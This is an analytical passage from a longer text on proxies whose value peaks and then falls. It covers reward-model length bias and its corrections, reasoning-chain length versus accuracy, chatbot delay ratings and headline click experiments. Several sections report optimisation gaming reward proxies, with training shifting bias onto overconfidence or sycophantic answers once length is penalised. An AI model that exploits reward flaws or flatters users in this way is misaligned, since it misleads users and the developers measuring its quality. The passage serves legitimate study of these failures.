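In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 American adults do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each reply, then produced text at the same speed for everyone. GPT-4o wrote the replies in every group.

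People rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Ratings after both longer waits were significantly higher than after the shortest, but did not differ significantly from each other. Usefulness was significantly higher at 9 seconds than at 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but no other pair of delays differed significantly, so the tests leave open what happens after 9 seconds. They do not support the paper's description of usefulness as "peaking" at 9 seconds, which suggests a later fall, or the statement in its abstract that people found 2-second replies less useful than those after either longer wait.

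A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the change in the thoughtfulness rating from 9 to 20 seconds at 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.25 to +0.29. That fits a plateau well, but it also fits a decline most of the way back to the 2-second rating. The groups are also not quite random, because the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than the assigned one. In the 2-second group, that allowed only 0.4 seconds of leeway, so the people excluded from that group may have been mainly those with slow connections.

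Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking, and about 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance or trust, but it changed how thoughtful and useful people found replies from the same model. This is a problem for anyone who uses human ratings as the target, because a developer who maximised rated thoughtfulness could improve the score by adding a pause.

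People may take a pause as a sign of thought in a writing assistant but as a lapse in a conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with animated characters that responded at different speeds. The fastest, with a 1.5-second delay, was the favourite of 31 people, and 33 disliked the slowest, at 6.5 seconds. If speed had made no difference, each count would have been about 18. Longer delays also reduced trust and willingness to continue the conversation.

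### Why a linear penalty only moves the optimum

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed number of points per token from the reward. Suppose the reward is the straight line fitted to the answer-length example, which rises by 3 points per hundred words. No fixed penalty then makes the optimiser stop at 300 words. It produces the longest answer allowed if the penalty is below 3 points per hundred words and the shortest if the penalty is above that, while at exactly 3 every length scores the same.

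If reward rises more slowly as answers get longer, a length penalty can make the score peak at a length set by the penalty's size. Suppose a reward model has correctly learned the benefit of longer answers from the earlier cost-and-benefit example, 12(1 − 2^(−x)), where x is length in hundreds of words, but ignores the effort of reading. A penalty of λ points per hundred words puts the best-scoring length at log₂(8.3/λ) hundred words. That is 406 words for λ = 0.5, 306 for λ = 1 and 206 for λ = 2. Only λ = 1 gives the right length, because it equals the reader's actual effort. Choosing the right penalty therefore takes the same knowledge of the target as choosing the right cap.

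A straight-line correction can even create a hump. For example, a hypothetical reward model's length bias might add 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, which simplifies the shape Zhao and colleagues found. If answer lengths are evenly spread from 0 to 300 tokens, the line that best fits this bias rises by 0.26 points per 100 tokens.

| Length (tokens) | Bias | Penalty | Bias left over |
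|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The corrected reward now favours answers of 100 tokens for reasons unrelated to quality. Because this leftover bias has no correlation with length over the whole range, a developer who checks the correlation will conclude that the correction worked.

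Length penalties have a mixed record. When Singhal and colleagues added one, training failed to raise the reward on general and technical questions. On dialogue, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training. Rescaling the reward worked better on the general questions. It cut answers from 230 tokens to 128, and they still won 49% of comparisons, so the extra hundred tokens had made almost no difference to those judges.

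### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Other methods try to confine the effect of length to one part of the reward model, which developers can then discard. Shen and colleagues train two models together to predict people's choices, a main model with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million. The smaller model learns faster and receives inputs with random noise added to obscure their meaning, so it should pick up crude patterns such as length and leave the main model to learn the rest. After training, only the main model supplies the reward. However, the smaller model isn't restricted to learning length, and it could also absorb other simple features that people do value.

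ODIN, a method from 2024, uses one model with two output heads. Training pushes the part of the score that correlates with length into one head, so developers can use the other alone. Like a penalty, ODIN measures the link with length by a linear correlation. Zhao and colleagues instead train the reward model to predict people's choices while staying uncorrelated with the curve their small network has fitted.

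They compared the methods using best-of-n with n = 8. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with the starting model's, and a statistical adjustment removed the estimated effect of length on GPT-4's choices.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: adjusted win rate | Tokens | Gemma2-9B: adjusted win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3% | 148 | 62.9% | 179 |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 62.7% | 158 |
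| ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 63.5% | 168 |
| Fitted curve | 72.6% | 125 | 66.7% | 123 |

The fitted curve did best on both models, though only slightly better than ODIN on the first. It also made the reward models' agreement with people depend less on whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response. With Gemma2-9B, agreement fell from 81% to 69% when people preferred the longer response and rose from 48% to 66% when they preferred the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, in which case removing all correlation with length would remove some real information about quality.

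### Correcting the scores afterwards

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so some methods adjust the scores of a finished one. Huang and colleagues (2025) use a flexible local regression to estimate how reward varies with length across many answers, then subtract the estimate from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested this calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.316 to 0.037.

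That figure pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt. Among such answers, the four newer reward models all ended with negative correlations, three of which were stronger than the original correlations. On school mathematics, all five models ended with positive correlations, which were stronger than before for the four newer models. One model's best-of-n accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

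Pooling answers to different questions can mislead. Suppose a simple question gets answers of 100 and 200 words, both scoring 1, and a harder one gets answers of 300 and 400 words, both scoring 3. Length makes no difference within either question, but across all four answers the reward rises by 0.8 points per hundred words. Subtracting that slope removes the pooled correlation but leaves the longer answer to each question 0.8 points behind the shorter one, so best-of-n would always pick the shorter answer.

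Fein and colleagues adjust the reward model's internal activity instead. They take the difference between its average over long correct answers and its average over short correct ones as the direction that represents length, and remove that direction before the model computes its score. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Largely the same researchers re-tested Huang's calibration, and they had a competing method, but this does not affect the distinction between pooled and within-prompt correlations.

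### Multiplying instead of subtracting

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) object to subtracting a length penalty from an answer's score because this rewards brevity regardless of quality. Suppose a good 300-word answer scores 0.9 and a useless 10-word answer scores 0.1. With a penalty of 0.3 per hundred words, the good answer drops to 0 and the useless one to 0.07, so training favours the useless one.

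The problem gets worse under GRPO, a common training method that draws a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all the answers in a group have the same quality score, their rewards differ only in the length penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of that penalty, so a tiny penalty pushes as hard towards short answers as a large one.

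Li and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

new reward = reward × 1/(1 + α · length/average length in the group)

An answer with a reward of zero now gains nothing by being short. In the example, where the average length is 155 words, α = 1 gives the good answer 0.31 and the useless one 0.09. But if α is above about 5.9, the useless answer again scores higher, because the formula approaches reward per word as α grows. The cancellation also still happens if all the answers in a group have the same positive reward. To limit such side effects, Li and colleagues choose α so that a top-scoring answer of average length keeps a positive advantage. They report that their method, GR³, performs about as well as training without length control while producing much shorter text.

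Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested GR³ on open-ended tasks, where rewards are graded and often close together. Three answers might have rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and lengths of 400, 200 and 150 words. Even with α at 0.1, the best answer drops from first to last in the group, and training makes the model less likely to produce it. When they applied GR³ to stored groups of answers, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign. When they first converted the same rewards to pass or fail, 0.3% did.

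They then trained two language models with GR³. The answers were about a third shorter than those from training for quality alone, but the models kept only 70% to 76% of the quality gain. Their own method first calculates advantages from quality, then adds a bonus only for short answers that are already above average. It kept 98% to 102% of the gain at a similar length.

These results need independent confirmation because they come from the inventors of a rival method. The "quality gain" is an average over three benchmarks, and scores did not rise on all of them. On the larger model, training for quality alone raised the scores for dialogue and creative writing but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 53.0 to 40.1, so length control had no gain to preserve on that benchmark.

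### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A correction may remove the preference for length and still make the answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a current reward model. They used length penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
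| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

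Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, in which optimisation exploits another flaw in the proxy once a correction suppresses the first. Confidence is a likely substitute for length because expressions of doubt add words and reward models tend to score them low. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, reward models chose the correct answer about 23% less often when it began with an admission of uncertainty. However, the experiment doesn't establish how much of the fall in accuracy came from overconfidence, because shorter answers may also have left out steps that helped the model get the facts right.

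The effect can appear even if the reward for confidence never changes. Suppose length and confidence are both normally distributed across a model's answers, each with a variance of 1, and the reward adds one point per unit of each. For the tilted policy with λ = 1, the average of each feature shifts by its covariance with the reward. The table shows these shifts when length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 or +0.5 in the starting model.

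| Correlation | Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Length and confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | Confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 | Length and confidence | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| +0.5 | Confidence only | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the shift in confidence when length and confidence are negatively correlated, because rewarding length had been holding confidence back. When the correlation is positive, removing that reward reduces the shift. The two cases differ in the language model being trained, not in the reward model.

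Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They hold the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the test data fixed and change only the starting model. The same correction can then succeed, shift the bias elsewhere or lower the true reward by overcorrecting. No score computed on the test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true reward.

Sycophancy is another possible substitute. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour such responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

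Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on correcting reward models reported enough to rule out substitution, in which a correction moves the bias to another feature. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. A correction that passes these tests could still have moved the bias to a feature they don't measure.

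## Reasoning length and accuracy

Many current language models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The length of that chain is another proxy, and accuracy, the target, seems to rise with it. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, note that reinforcement learning substantially improves models' reasoning and also tends to lengthen their chains. The target is easier to measure here than for ordinary answers, because a solution to a mathematics problem is right or wrong.

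### Hard questions have longer chains

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard one a hundred times each, and its chains are either short or long.

| Question | Short chains | Correct | Long chains | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard | 20 | 20% | 80 | 30% |
| Both together | 100 | 76% | 100 | 43% |

Long reasoning chains are more accurate than short ones on each question, but 33 points less accurate when the two questions are pooled, because most of the long chains come from the hard question.

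*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their correct answers averaged fewer than 3,000 tokens and their wrong ones more than 6,000. Across questions, length correlated with accuracy at −0.16 to −0.72, depending on the model and the problem set. All of these figures could arise even if longer reasoning never did any harm, because harder questions could lead to both longer answers and more errors.

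Correcting for difficulty is awkward because chains don't always get longer as questions get harder. In *Balancing the Reasoning Load*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) sampled ten answers to each question from several models. A model's chains were noticeably shorter on questions it never got right than on those it got right about a fifth of the time. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites evidence that a chain's length often reflects how close the problem is to the training data rather than how much computation the problem needs.

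### Different chains for the same question

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Su and colleagues drew ten answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated the accuracy at each rank. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the fourth-shortest answers were the most accurate for one model and the second-shortest for the other. On MATH, the second-shortest were the most accurate for the first model and the shortest for the second, so that last case shows no initial rise in accuracy.

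The evidence that accuracy first rises with length is also weak in the other three cases. If length made no difference, the most accurate of the ten length ranks would still fall between the shortest and the longest 80% of the time by chance. The evidence for the later fall looks stronger, but part of the fall may come from the experiment's limit of about 8,000 tokens. A chain that reaches the limit before giving an answer presumably counts as wrong, and wrong answers on MATH were long enough on average that many may have reached it.

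*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving out unfinished chains, and still finds that accuracy falls as chains get longer. For almost all models, the shortest chain for a question was 2.2 to 15.7 points more accurate than a randomly chosen one on mathematics tests. Across all tests, the longest chain was 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than a random one. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and also found that longer chains were less accurate, both overall and within individual problems. *SEER* (2025) reports the same pattern for two programming problems.

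Other studies do find a peak. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is most accurate on each mathematics problem within a certain range of reasoning lengths, which they call a "sweet spot", and substantially less accurate when its reasoning is longer. They later found signs of a sweet spot in two other models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Xia and colleagues drew 200 answers per question from a 14-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy rose and then fell with length on both easy and hard tasks. Accuracy peaked at a longer length on the hard tasks.

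*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate reasoning length only on questions that a model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Accuracy stayed high at nearly all lengths on easier questions and low at all lengths on harder ones. However, the method measured each reasoning chain's length relative to the average length of the correct answers to the same question. The relative lengths of the correct answers therefore average zero, but those of the wrong answers need not. With few correct answers per question, this would produce some peak near zero even if length had no effect on accuracy.

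Even a clear drop in accuracy as attempts at one question get longer doesn't show that length causes errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 attempts go straight to a solution in 3,000 tokens, and 95% of those are right. The other 20 start with a mistake and run to 9,000 tokens as the model looks for another approach, and 40% of those are right. The long attempts are 55 percentage points less accurate than the short ones. But stopping them at 3,000 tokens would lower accuracy further, because eight of them needed the extra 6,000 tokens to reach the right answer.

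*Re²* took reasoning chains that had led to wrong answers, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and had models continue from there. The more of the wrong chain the models were given, the less accurate their answers were. A bad start therefore lowers the chance of success, and if it also makes the chain longer, it can explain at least part of the fall in accuracy as chains get longer.

### Cutting a chain at different points

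A more direct test keeps the reasoning chain fixed and varies where it stops. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, using six open models and 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. They collected 16 chains per question from each model, divided them into steps of about 256 tokens, and had the model answer 16 times from each stopping point. On average, 64.3% of a chain's tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.03 points below the peak.

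The first figure is good evidence of wasted text, but the second overstates the harm. The loss is measured from the stopping point with the highest accuracy, so it is never negative, and random variation pushes it up. If a model had a 50% chance of being right at each of 30 stopping points, and 16 answers were sampled at each, the highest accuracy would average about 75%, which is 25 points above the true accuracy at the end. Random variation matters much less on questions that a model nearly always gets right. This may partly explain why the loss was 1.8 points on MATH problems but 17 points on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

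Guan and colleagues also compared each stopping point with the one before it, a method that doesn't require picking out a maximum. Early in a chain, a further step raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. Later, most steps made no difference, and in some stretches steps lowered accuracy more often than they raised it. This suggests that accuracy rises and then mostly flattens, with some real decline towards the end.

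*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) compares full reasoning chains with an ideal stopping rule that ends each chain at the first point where the model's answer is correct. The table shows the results for two models without images. AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full chain | First correct point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
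| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

Full chains were much more accurate than no reasoning in every row, so nothing in the table suggests that average accuracy follows an inverted U. The last column uses a separate stopping point for each chain, chosen by looking up the correct answer, so it isn't part of the same curve. The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions the model answered correctly at some point but not at the end.

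Some of those right answers may be lucky. A model that guessed afresh among four options at each of ten stopping points would be right at the end 25% of the time, but right at least once 94% of the time. Real answers at neighbouring points are much less independent. Caldarella and colleagues also argue against luck as the explanation, because in tests with images they found more lost answers on questions without answer options (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). This is evidence against pure guessing, although the questions without options may also have been harder.

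A stopping rule without access to the correct answers did much worse. Caldarella and colleagues stopped each chain once its answer had stayed the same for five steps, which made the chains about half as long but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two steps lowered accuracy to 63.2%. They also report that once a chain had reached a right answer, the probability that its answer was still right dropped to about 0.2 after roughly 100 more steps. This figure includes only chains that continued for that long, and many of them probably belong to hard questions.

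### Training models to reason for different lengths

Nohara and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the strength of a length penalty to produce versions with different average lengths of reasoning chains. On many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, for example, the best penalised version of the largest model was right 24.7% of the time with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty was right 19.5% of the time with more than 12,000.

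That difference is about one and a half questions out of 30, and for one of the three models, training without a penalty worked as well as the best penalised version or slightly better. Training also limited answers to about 16,000 tokens. If the tests used the same limit, some of the fall may come from answers that were cut off.

Longer chains could make single answers less accurate on average while making the most frequent answer more accurate. Suppose that with short chains a model answers one question correctly 95% of the time. It answers a second correctly 35% of the time but gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time. With long chains, it answers the first correctly 70% of the time and the second 50%, and its wrong answers vary. The average accuracy of single answers falls from 65% to 60%, but the most frequent answer is now correct on both questions instead of only the first. Nohara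 and colleagues found this pattern in their trained models, where single answers became more scattered but the most frequent one was more often correct. For someone who takes the most frequent of many answers, accuracy may therefore start to fall at a longer chain length than for someone who draws only one, or may not fall at all within the range tested.

He and colleagues included the proxy in the reward, which was 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus that grew with length. The chains became longer, but late in training the extra length tended to come with more repetition. The optimisation curve therefore doesn't show the effect of more reasoning of the original kind.

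Rewarding brevity can also backfire. When length was penalized instead of rewarded, one of their models wrote shorter reasoning chains at first, then longer ones again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. Su and colleagues had more success with training that always favored the shorter of two answers, whether or not it was correct. Answers became 30% to 60% shorter, and accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. Most of the reduction came from wrong answers, but correct ones also became 10% to 25% shorter.

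### Accumulating errors

Wu and colleagues, in *When More Is Less*, use a trade-off to explain why accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Dividing a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but errors accumulate over a longer chain. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) summarises the simplest version, in which a model of ability M that divides a problem of difficulty T into N steps has an error rate of T/(NM) at each step.

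That error rate isn't enough to produce a hump. If one wrong step ruins the answer, accuracy is (1 − T/(NM))^N, which keeps rising with N towards e^(−T/M). A hump appears if each step also carries a fixed risk s of a slip, no matter how easy the step is:

accuracy = [(1 − T/(NM)) · (1 − s)]^N.

Setting the slope of this curve to zero gives the best number of steps,

N* = T/(M · x), where x/(1 − x) + log(1 − x) = −log(1 − s).

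For small s, x is roughly √(2s). The table uses a risk of 1% per step.

| Steps | Accuracy, T/M = 0.5 | Accuracy, T/M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 56% | 30% |
| 8 | 55% | 32% |
| 16 | 51% | 30% |
| 32 | 44% | 26% |
| 100 | 22% | 13% |

The best number of steps doubles when the difficulty doubles, from four to eight in this example, and halves when the model's ability doubles. As with best-of-n, the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

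*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a different theory that also predicts shorter optimal chains for more capable models. It cites results from Wu and colleagues in which larger models did best after training on shorter chains, but objects that their explanation depends on specific assumptions about how errors grow with difficulty.

Another weakness is the assumption that one wrong step ruins the answer. Marjanović and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 typically reaches an interim solution and then checks or reworks it several times. If those checks catch errors, accuracy can keep rising with length. But the researchers also found that the model often returned to approaches it had already considered, and rechecking them is less likely to reveal anything new.

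### Limits of attention

Guo and colleagues propose that the risk of error grows as the chain gets longer. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and they argue that it becomes more diffuse over a long chain, so the model loses track of exact intermediate states. In their formula, the error rate at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the initial rate, γ measures how quickly attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which it stays usable. The probability of m steps without an error is then at most

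exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

With illustrative values, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The limit on accuracy is then 78% after 10 steps and 34% after 30, which matches the accuracy of the language model GPT-4o on puzzles that take at least that many moves. A constant error rate that gave 78% at 10 steps would give 47% at 30, so GPT-4o's faster decline supports an increasing error rate.

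However, these figures compare puzzles that need different numbers of moves, so they don't show what happens when a model reasons for longer about the same puzzle. Guo and colleagues describe the depth at which accuracy drops below 50%, typically 19 to 31 moves, as the point beyond which extended reasoning does harm. But in their formula, accuracy falls from the first step, and 50% is not a turning point. For accuracy to rise before it falls, the formula would need to include some benefit from extra steps, such as the easier steps in Wu and colleagues' model.

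To support their explanation, the researchers trained a model on reasoning chains of the optimal length, which improved accuracy by only 0.9 points. Asking for longer reasoning improved it by 0.8 points. They take this as evidence that the limit lies in the model's architecture and not in a preference for the wrong length. This doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the predictions they tested against were their own extrapolations from a generic "preference-based" account. Letting models use tools made a much larger difference. On one set of puzzles, accuracy was 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% without. The attention channel the researchers could measure also accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires.

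Neither explanation accounts for every right answer that a model loses. Caldarella and colleagues had another language model classify 4,842 reasoning chains that reached a right answer but ended with a wrong one, all from questions with images. Calculation errors were never the most common type of error. Most chains went wrong through unsupported conclusions or a new misreading of the image. In one case, a model counted six bricks correctly, then decided that two were missing and changed its answer to five.

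### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Whether accuracy falls also depends on the task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. Tasks already known to give larger models more trouble than smaller ones showed little decline with longer reasoning either. The researchers therefore built five tasks of their own to find conditions under which longer reasoning does harm, and counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than two points and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. (For tasks with numerical predictions, they used a threshold on the size of the error.)

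Accuracy did fall with longer reasoning for some combinations of model and task. This is evidence that longer reasoning can hurt, but the researchers chose the tasks to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how often users will encounter it.

### Why one length target cannot suit all questions

Even when longer reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy, the minimum length needed for a correct answer can differ from question to question. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compares prompts that ask for different styles of reasoning, such as bullet points or numbers only. On one example question, prompts that produced more than a certain number of tokens led to a correct answer and the others didn't, with two exceptions. If one question needs 200 tokens and another needs 2,000, a target of 1,000 wastes 800 tokens on the first and fails on the second.

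*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* likewise finds no single optimal length for AIME problems, because their difficulty varies. The hardest group it tested had no clear best length, although very long chains still did worse.

Guan and colleagues estimated how much models could gain if reasoning length were chosen with perfect hindsight. Full chains gave an average accuracy of 72.3%. Choosing between no reasoning and a full chain for each question raised this to about 73%, and using the best token limit for each question raised it to about 76%. Choosing a separate stopping point for every chain gave about 81%, though random variation inflates this figure more than the others. The token savings were larger than the gains in accuracy, since ideal limits for each question matched the accuracy of full chains with 35% of the original token budget. None of the three published methods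 they tested reached the ideal result for its type.

Training methods can set a separate target length for each question, but they have to estimate it from the model's own answers. *ShorterBetter* (2025) uses the length of the shortest correct answer in a sample, though that answer may be a lucky guess. Xia and colleagues use the average length of correct answers to questions of similar difficulty. Compared with standard training, their method shortened answers by 12% and raised accuracy by 1.85%.

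He and colleagues instead compare the shorter half of a question's answers with the longer half, then reward shorter or longer answers depending on which half was more accurate. This improved accuracy by up to 4 points on one mathematics competition, and one model used 37% fewer tokens than before training. But if the longer answers did worse because their reasoning began with a mistake, the method will reward shorter answers on questions where a model needs more reasoning to correct its mistakes.

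## Clicks and engagement in field experiments

Online publishers and platforms can randomly assign visitors to different versions of a page, which makes it easier to separate causes from correlations than with reasoning length. But the goal is harder to measure, because platforms usually record only clicks or visits, not what visitors got out of them.

### Vague and concrete headlines

Some publishers write "curiosity gap" headlines, which leave out part of the story so that readers will click to find out the rest. Experiments on whether this works have had mixed results. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine earlier results. In three, such headlines did significantly worse than ordinary summaries, in two they did significantly better, and four were inconclusive. They argue that the results differ because readers lose interest when a headline contains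 either too little information or too much, so the effect of adding some depends on how much is already there. Similarly, in earlier laboratory work with trivia questions, people were most curious about an answer when they were about half sure of it.

To test this, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias used the archives of Upworthy, a publisher known for clickbait. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors to its site. The researchers compared only headlines that had appeared with the same image, which left 8,977 tests and 35,910 headlines. They had little room to choose a curve to suit the results, because the journal accepted their plan before they ran the main analysis, and they had kept the data for that analysis separate from the pilot data in which they first saw the pattern.

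They scored each headline's concreteness from 0 to 5 by averaging existing human ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62, and any name of a person, place or organisation counts as 5. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the average ratings from 176 people who rated 320 of the headlines directly, so the scale is usable but rough.

In the model they fitted, the effect of extra concreteness depends on m, the average concreteness of all the headlines in the same test. Making a headline two standard deviations more concrete changes the log-odds of a click by about

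0.168 − 0.058m.

The change is positive when the headlines in a test are vague, reaches zero at about m = 2.9, and is negative above that. The table gives the model's predictions at both ends of the scale, for headlines one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Headlines in the test | Average concreteness | Clicks on the less concrete headline | Clicks on the more concrete headline |
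|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguest | 2.06 | 0.86% | 0.91% |
| Most concrete | 4.41 | 1.17% | 1.06% |

The effect is significantly positive below 2.58 (8.7% of the tests) and significantly negative above 3.06 (50.9%). The fall is therefore better supported than the rise. Only about 780 tests lie in the range where concreteness helps. The model also makes the effect change linearly along the scale, so its estimate for the vaguest tests depends partly on the thousands of tests elsewhere. Estimating the effect from the vaguest tests alone would check the rise more directly.

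The click rates in the table also rise from the top row to the bottom one. For the average headline, the model's coefficients imply a click rate of 0.88% in the vaguest tests and 1.12% in the most concrete ones, with no hump in between. Those tests were about different stories, and the stories that were given concrete headlines may have been more interesting. The evidence for a hump comes from comparisons within tests, where Upworthy assigned the headlines at random. But each test covers only a small part of the scale, so combining the slopes into one curve assumes that different stories share roughly the same curve. Upworthy's writers also changed more than concreteness. For example, a headline that names a celebrity scores higher on the scale, but readers may respond to the celebrity.

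The curve poorly predicts how any single headline will do. The effect of concreteness varies between tests with a standard deviation of 0.37, several times the average effect at either end of the curve. Even in tests with the vaguest headlines, the more concrete headline would do worse about 45% of the time under the model. Upworthy's readers may also have liked vague headlines more than most people do, which would put their peak at a lower level of concreteness.

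The click rate here rises and then falls as headlines become more concrete. The study did not measure how a story's value to readers changes as clicks increase. An editor who adjusts concreteness to get more clicks will stop near the peak, because clicks fall beyond it. Clicks would be an inverted-U proxy if readers became worse off while the click rate was still rising, as in the clickbait models, but click rates cannot show whether this happens.

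*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* measured whether people chose to read, which is a step closer to benefit than curiosity is. Participants took a short test on each chapter of an article, and some saw their scores before deciding whether to read the chapter or skip it. Seeing a score of 33% made people more likely to read than seeing no score, which fits the idea that moderate knowledge gaps attract people. The experiment randomised whether people saw their scores, but the scores depended on what each person knew, so a difference between low and high scorers could reflect other differences between them as well as the scores they saw.

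### Why two groups cannot show a hump

Most of the earlier headline studies compared two styles, and most website tests (A/B tests) also compare two versions. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so a comparison of two groups can't show whether the relationship is curved. In the answer-length example, where quality peaks at 300 words, the result of a two-group experiment depends on which two lengths the experimenter picks.

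| Lengths compared (words) | Quality | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 5 and 8 | Longer is better |
| 100 and 500 | 5 and 5 | Length makes no difference |
| 200 and 600 | 8 and 0 | Longer is worse |

All three conclusions are correct for the lengths compared, but none shows that there is a peak. Detecting a peak takes at least three groups, with the middle one doing better than the other two. Groups at 100, 300 and 500 words would show it, but groups at 100, 200 and 250 would not, because all three are on the rising side of the curve.

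An experiment with a third group also has to be large enough to detect two differences, one between the middle group and each of the others. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the chance that both succeed is between 64% and 80%. Companies that size their experiments to detect one difference will miss some humps, even with three groups in the right places.

### Advertising on Pandora

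*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Pandora, an American internet radio service, varied the advertising that almost 35 million listeners heard between June 2014 and April 2016. Listeners got three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements in each. Each of the nine combinations went to about 1.8 million people, who kept the same one for 21 months. Another 18 million formed a control group with the usual schedule of four breaks an hour, averaging 1.5 advertisements each.

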